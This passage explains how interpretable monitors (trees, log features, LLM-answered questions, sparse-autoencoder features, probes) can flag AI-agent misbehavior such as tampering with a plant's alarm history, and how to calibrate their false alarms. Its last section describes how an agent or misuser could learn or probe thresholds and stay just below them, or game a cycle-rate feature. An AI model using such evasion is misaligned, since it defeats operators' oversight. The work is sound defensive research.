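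*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor that had a similar problem. The monitor predicts safety violations by reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. It uses the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total reward that will follow each possible action. It divides each Q-value by a fixed width, rounds up, and treats all situations with the same results as one state. With a width of 0.2, Q-values of 1.31 and 0.48 become 7 and 3, and so do 1.25 and 0.55. The monitor's features record which of these states the agent has visited so far. The table shows the results for 1,000 new runs of each task.

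| Task | States used as features | Violations caught | False alarms | Average share of the run left at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Driving on a highway | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

Zolfagharian and colleagues used a random forest as the monitor because it was more accurate than a single tree, but they give the figures only in the paper's supplementary files. A single tree would still have been hard to read, because its splits would test whether the agent had visited a numbered state, such as state 1,204. An auditor would have to look at many situations from that state and guess what they have in common.

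### Features from logs

Suppose the pump plant's operators use an AI agent to order parts and update maintenance records, and want to be alerted if it tampers with a pump's alarm history. The simplest features come from a log of the agent's actions, such as which files it edited and how many of its commands failed. A program can record these features exactly, and their names accurately describe what they measure.

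This can work well for ordinary software. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2025), in *How Execution Features Relate to Failures*, trained decision trees to separate failing from passing runs of a program. In their example, a function should return the middle of three numbers, x, y and z, but line 6 wrongly returns y. The tree has two splits and predicts a failure if line 6 ran and y was less than x. A programmer can see from the tree which line is faulty and when it causes a failure.

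Smytzek and colleagues tested the method on 1,777 faulty student programs, with 400 new inputs for each. The trees classified 89.4% of the runs correctly and made no mistakes on half of the programs. They report that trees matched or beat other classifiers in preliminary tests, but give no figures. Failures were common in the test runs, since the published precision and sensitivity imply that about 54% of them failed.

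AI agents are harder to judge from their logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each step of an agent's run to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit". Its monitor sets one threshold on how often the run repeats itself (the cycle rate) and another on how many types of activity it includes. A tree with two splits could express the same rule.

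On runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix software faults, the monitor caught 95.5% of the failures, on average 32% of the way through the run. Its precision was 85.9%, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagged runs were only slightly more likely to fail than average. The monitor's F1 was 0.904, while flagging every run would have scored 0.914. It did better on airline customer service, where flagged runs failed 1.27 times as often as average. On retail customer service, flagged runs failed slightly less often than average.

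The logs contain more information than these two thresholds use. A logistic regression with 34 features from the SWE-agent logs had a ROC-AUC of 0.813, and boosted trees scored 0.799 in a separate test. Cho and colleagues did not test a small decision tree on its own with these features, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy a readable model could keep.

A log feature can be measured exactly and still be a poor guide to what is going wrong. Failed SWE-agent coding runs returned to an earlier activity 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 times for successful ones. In web browsing tasks, failed runs had fewer returns than successful ones, 6.4 compared with 9.9. An auditor who interpreted a high cycle rate as "stuck in a loop" would be right about many of the coding runs but wrong about the browsing runs.

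### Answers to plain questions

A log can show that the plant's agent edited an alarm history, but not whether it had a good reason. A language model could read the work orders and answer whether anyone asked for the edit, and the tree can then split on that answer.

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, grow whole trees from such questions, which they call Agentic Classification Trees. The method resembles CART, but it has to write each question instead of choosing a threshold:

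1. A language model answers a deliberately vague question about every training text, namely whether it belongs to "the positive class".
2. The program calculates the Gini impurity of the "yes" and "no" groups.
3. The language model compares texts that the question sorted correctly with texts that it sorted wrongly, and rewrites the question to separate them better.
4. After 10 or 20 rewrites, the program keeps the question with the lowest impurity and starts again in each branch.

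The vague question had an impurity of 0.495 on descriptions of patients with tuberculosis or an allergy. A rewritten question about severe symptoms lowered it to 0.470, and one about coughing up blood to 0.468. The program allows at most two uses of "and" or "or" in each question to keep it readable.

Grari and colleagues also tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model break its safety rules. The table shows the accuracy on 249 test prompts.

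| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single tree on word frequencies, depth 4 | 92.8% |
| Boosted trees on word frequencies | 96.8% |
| Tree of questions, depth 4, average of four language models | 93.4% |
| The same with the weakest of the four | 90.8% |
| The same with the strongest of the four | 98.8% |
| RoBERTa, a neural network trained on the task | 99.6% |

On average, the tree of questions beat the word tree by only one or two prompts, so its main advantage is that people can understand it. The researchers' word trees for other tasks split on words such as "our" and "any", which are exact features but do little to explain why a text is suspicious.

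Jailbreaks were common in these data, and the method may do much worse on rare events. In a set of bank records where 19.6% of customers had left, one tree of questions was 80.7% accurate, barely better than the 80.4% from predicting that everyone would stay, and its F1 was 0.09. As with the pump tree, anyone using such a tree to detect rare misbehavior would need to set the alarm threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm.

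The questions are easy to understand, but Grari and colleagues warn that the language model may hallucinate or answer them inconsistently. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three answers on a path are right only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. Someone may also write the text to mislead the model, as in a jailbreak. An auditor should therefore have people answer the same questions for a sample of cases from every leaf, including the leaves that never raise an alarm.

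### Features from sparse autoencoders

Logs and questions describe what an AI system reads, writes and does. A sparse autoencoder tries to make its activations readable instead. It is a second neural network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Vf + c.$$

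Training chooses the weights $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ is the price of using features. In a common version, each column of $V$ has a fixed length, so that the network cannot avoid the price by making the features tiny. For example, 4,000 activations might become 30,000 features, of which fewer than 100 are above zero at any one word.

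Because so few features are active at once, many respond to something a person can recognize. Researchers look at the texts where a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "deleting records". A tree could then test whether the "deleting records" feature is above 0.3.

The feature's value is exact and will be the same each time, but its name is a guess, usually based on the examples where the feature is strongest. A tree's threshold may lie among much weaker examples, where the feature may respond to something else. The feature may also stay at zero in some cases that fit its name. The auditor should therefore read texts with values just above and just below the threshold, and check separately how often the feature misses real deletions.

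The reconstruction also loses some information, and a type of misbehavior that rarely appears in the training data may not get a feature. None of the experiments described here used a tree with sparse-autoencoder features, so they don't show how accurate such a tree would be.

### Linear probes

A linear probe uses the activations directly, without naming them. Information about what a network is doing is often spread over many activations, and a probe can add up thousands of small signals, which a small tree cannot do. A probe also adds little computation, because the network computes the activations anyway. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that copying one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single input.

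Gao also measured the effect of adding activations to a text-only monitor. A word-based monitor set for at most 5% false alarms caught 37.7% of high-stakes requests, and adding activations raised this to 64.2%. For predicting whether a language model would refuse a request, adding activations raised sensitivity from 61.3% to 71.9%. A tree limited to readable features could miss some of the information in activations.

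A probe has thousands of weights, so nobody can check it by reading them. The plant could use the probe's score as a single feature in a small tree that raises an alarm only if the agent edits an alarm history and the score is high. An auditor could then see when the probe's score affects the result, but would still have to test whether the probe detects what its name suggests.

### Why a 5% setting can give 26.5%

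An engineer can set a monitor's false alarm rate to 5% by running it on safe cases and picking a threshold that 5% of their scores exceed. The rate will stay near 5% only if later safe cases have similar scores.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for AI models that control a simulated robot arm. One monitor, a small neural network, read the activations of the model controlling the arm. On new tasks, its 5% setting gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. A simpler monitor measured how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimeter. With a single threshold, its false alarm rates were 7.3% and 7.0% for two different models. However, the simpler monitor was tested on new runs of familiar tasks rather than on unfamiliar tasks, so the comparison does not show that simple rules carry over better.

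Even 7% was too many. For the first of the two models, 13.7% of runs failed and the simple rule caught 87.9% of those. Stopping a failing run early saved about 0.09 times the cost of a reset, while a false alarm cost about 1.24 resets. The rule would therefore break even at a false alarm rate of

$$\frac{0.137 \times 0.879 \times 0.09}{0.863 \times 1.24} = 1.0\%.$$

Stopping every unfinished run at step 168, without using any sensor, cost less than following the rule. Every failed run reached the 220-step limit, so the step count alone was a good monitor.

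Gao found a similar shift with AI agents that read messages containing planted instructions. An agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor. Two monitors set to allow at most 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If those cases had been like the ones used to set the threshold, a rate of 18.7% or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

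False alarms also need to be counted over whole tasks. If each safe action has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a task of ten safe actions has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of raising at least one. A setting chosen for single actions can therefore be useless for long tasks.

A monitor with a high ROC-AUC can still have this problem. Another of Gao's monitors had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This can happen, for example, if 8% of safe attempts score higher than every unsafe one and the other 92% score lower. The ROC-AUC is then 0.92, but any threshold that only 5% of safe attempts exceed is above the score of every unsafe attempt. The test had fewer unsafe cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance, so the zero is not a precise estimate.

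Confirming a stricter limit on false alarms takes more safe cases. By the same $3/n$ bound as for leaves without failures, an engineer needs about 60 independent safe cases to be confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. One of Gao's tests, on web tasks, had only 23 safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit. Repeated attempts at the same task do not count as independent cases.

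A small tree's settings can also fail to carry over, but the cause is easier to find. Suppose the plant's agent starts archiving old alarm histories every month. A tree that treats any edit to an alarm history as suspicious will raise many false alarms, and anyone who reads the rule can see why. With a probe, the plant would see only that the scores had risen.

### No direct comparison on rare misbehavior

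None of these six studies directly compares a shallow tree, a random forest and logistic regression on rare misbehavior by an AI system. The table shows how common the events were in the studies that come closest, and which models have published results.

| Study | Event | Share of test cases | Models with published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Safety violation by an agent | 6% to 13% | Random forest |
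| Smytzek and colleagues | Failure of a student's program | About 54% | Single tree |
| Grari and colleagues | Jailbreak prompt | Not rare | Single trees, boosted trees, neural networks |
| Cho and colleagues | Failure of SWE-agent | 84% | Two-threshold rule, logistic regression, boosted trees, neural network |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Failure of a robot arm | 11% to 14% | One-threshold rules, neural networks |

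Most of these events are also failures rather than misbehavior. A monitor that detects when an agent cannot fix a software fault may miss an agent that hides what it did, and vice versa.

A direct comparison would take many runs and a lot of labor. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 runs, and someone has to recognize the misbehavior when it occurs. Researchers can provoke misbehavior instead, but staged cases may differ from real ones, and a threshold set on staged cases may not work on real ones. Results from medicine and civil war forecasting suggest that logistic regression could do about as well as a forest, but they don't show how either would compare with a small tree on an agent's logs.

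### Who should know the thresholds?

Publishing a small tree helps auditors, but it also helps anyone who wants to avoid an alarm, as the contractor could by adjusting a pressure gauge. Someone misusing the plant's agent could keep its edits just below a published limit.

The AI system itself could also learn to stay just below the alarm threshold. If developers train an agent on runs that did not set off the alarm, training may favor this behavior even if nobody intends it.

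Secrecy gives only limited protection. Someone who can make repeated attempts and see when the alarm sounds can work out a single threshold fairly quickly. This is also possible with a forest or a probe, but usually harder. Secrecy also removes much of the reason for using a tree.

The plant could publish the features and the general form of the rules, and give the exact thresholds only to auditors who agree to keep them private. It could also have people review a random sample of runs that didn't set off an alarm, which would reveal some of the cases that stay just below a threshold.

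The choice of features matters more than keeping the tree secret. An agent can easily lower its cycle rate by adding a few different steps, but it cannot delete an alarm history without the deletion appearing in the log, provided the log is complete and the agent cannot change it. A rule that flags every such deletion can be public, because an agent can avoid the alarm only by leaving the history alone.
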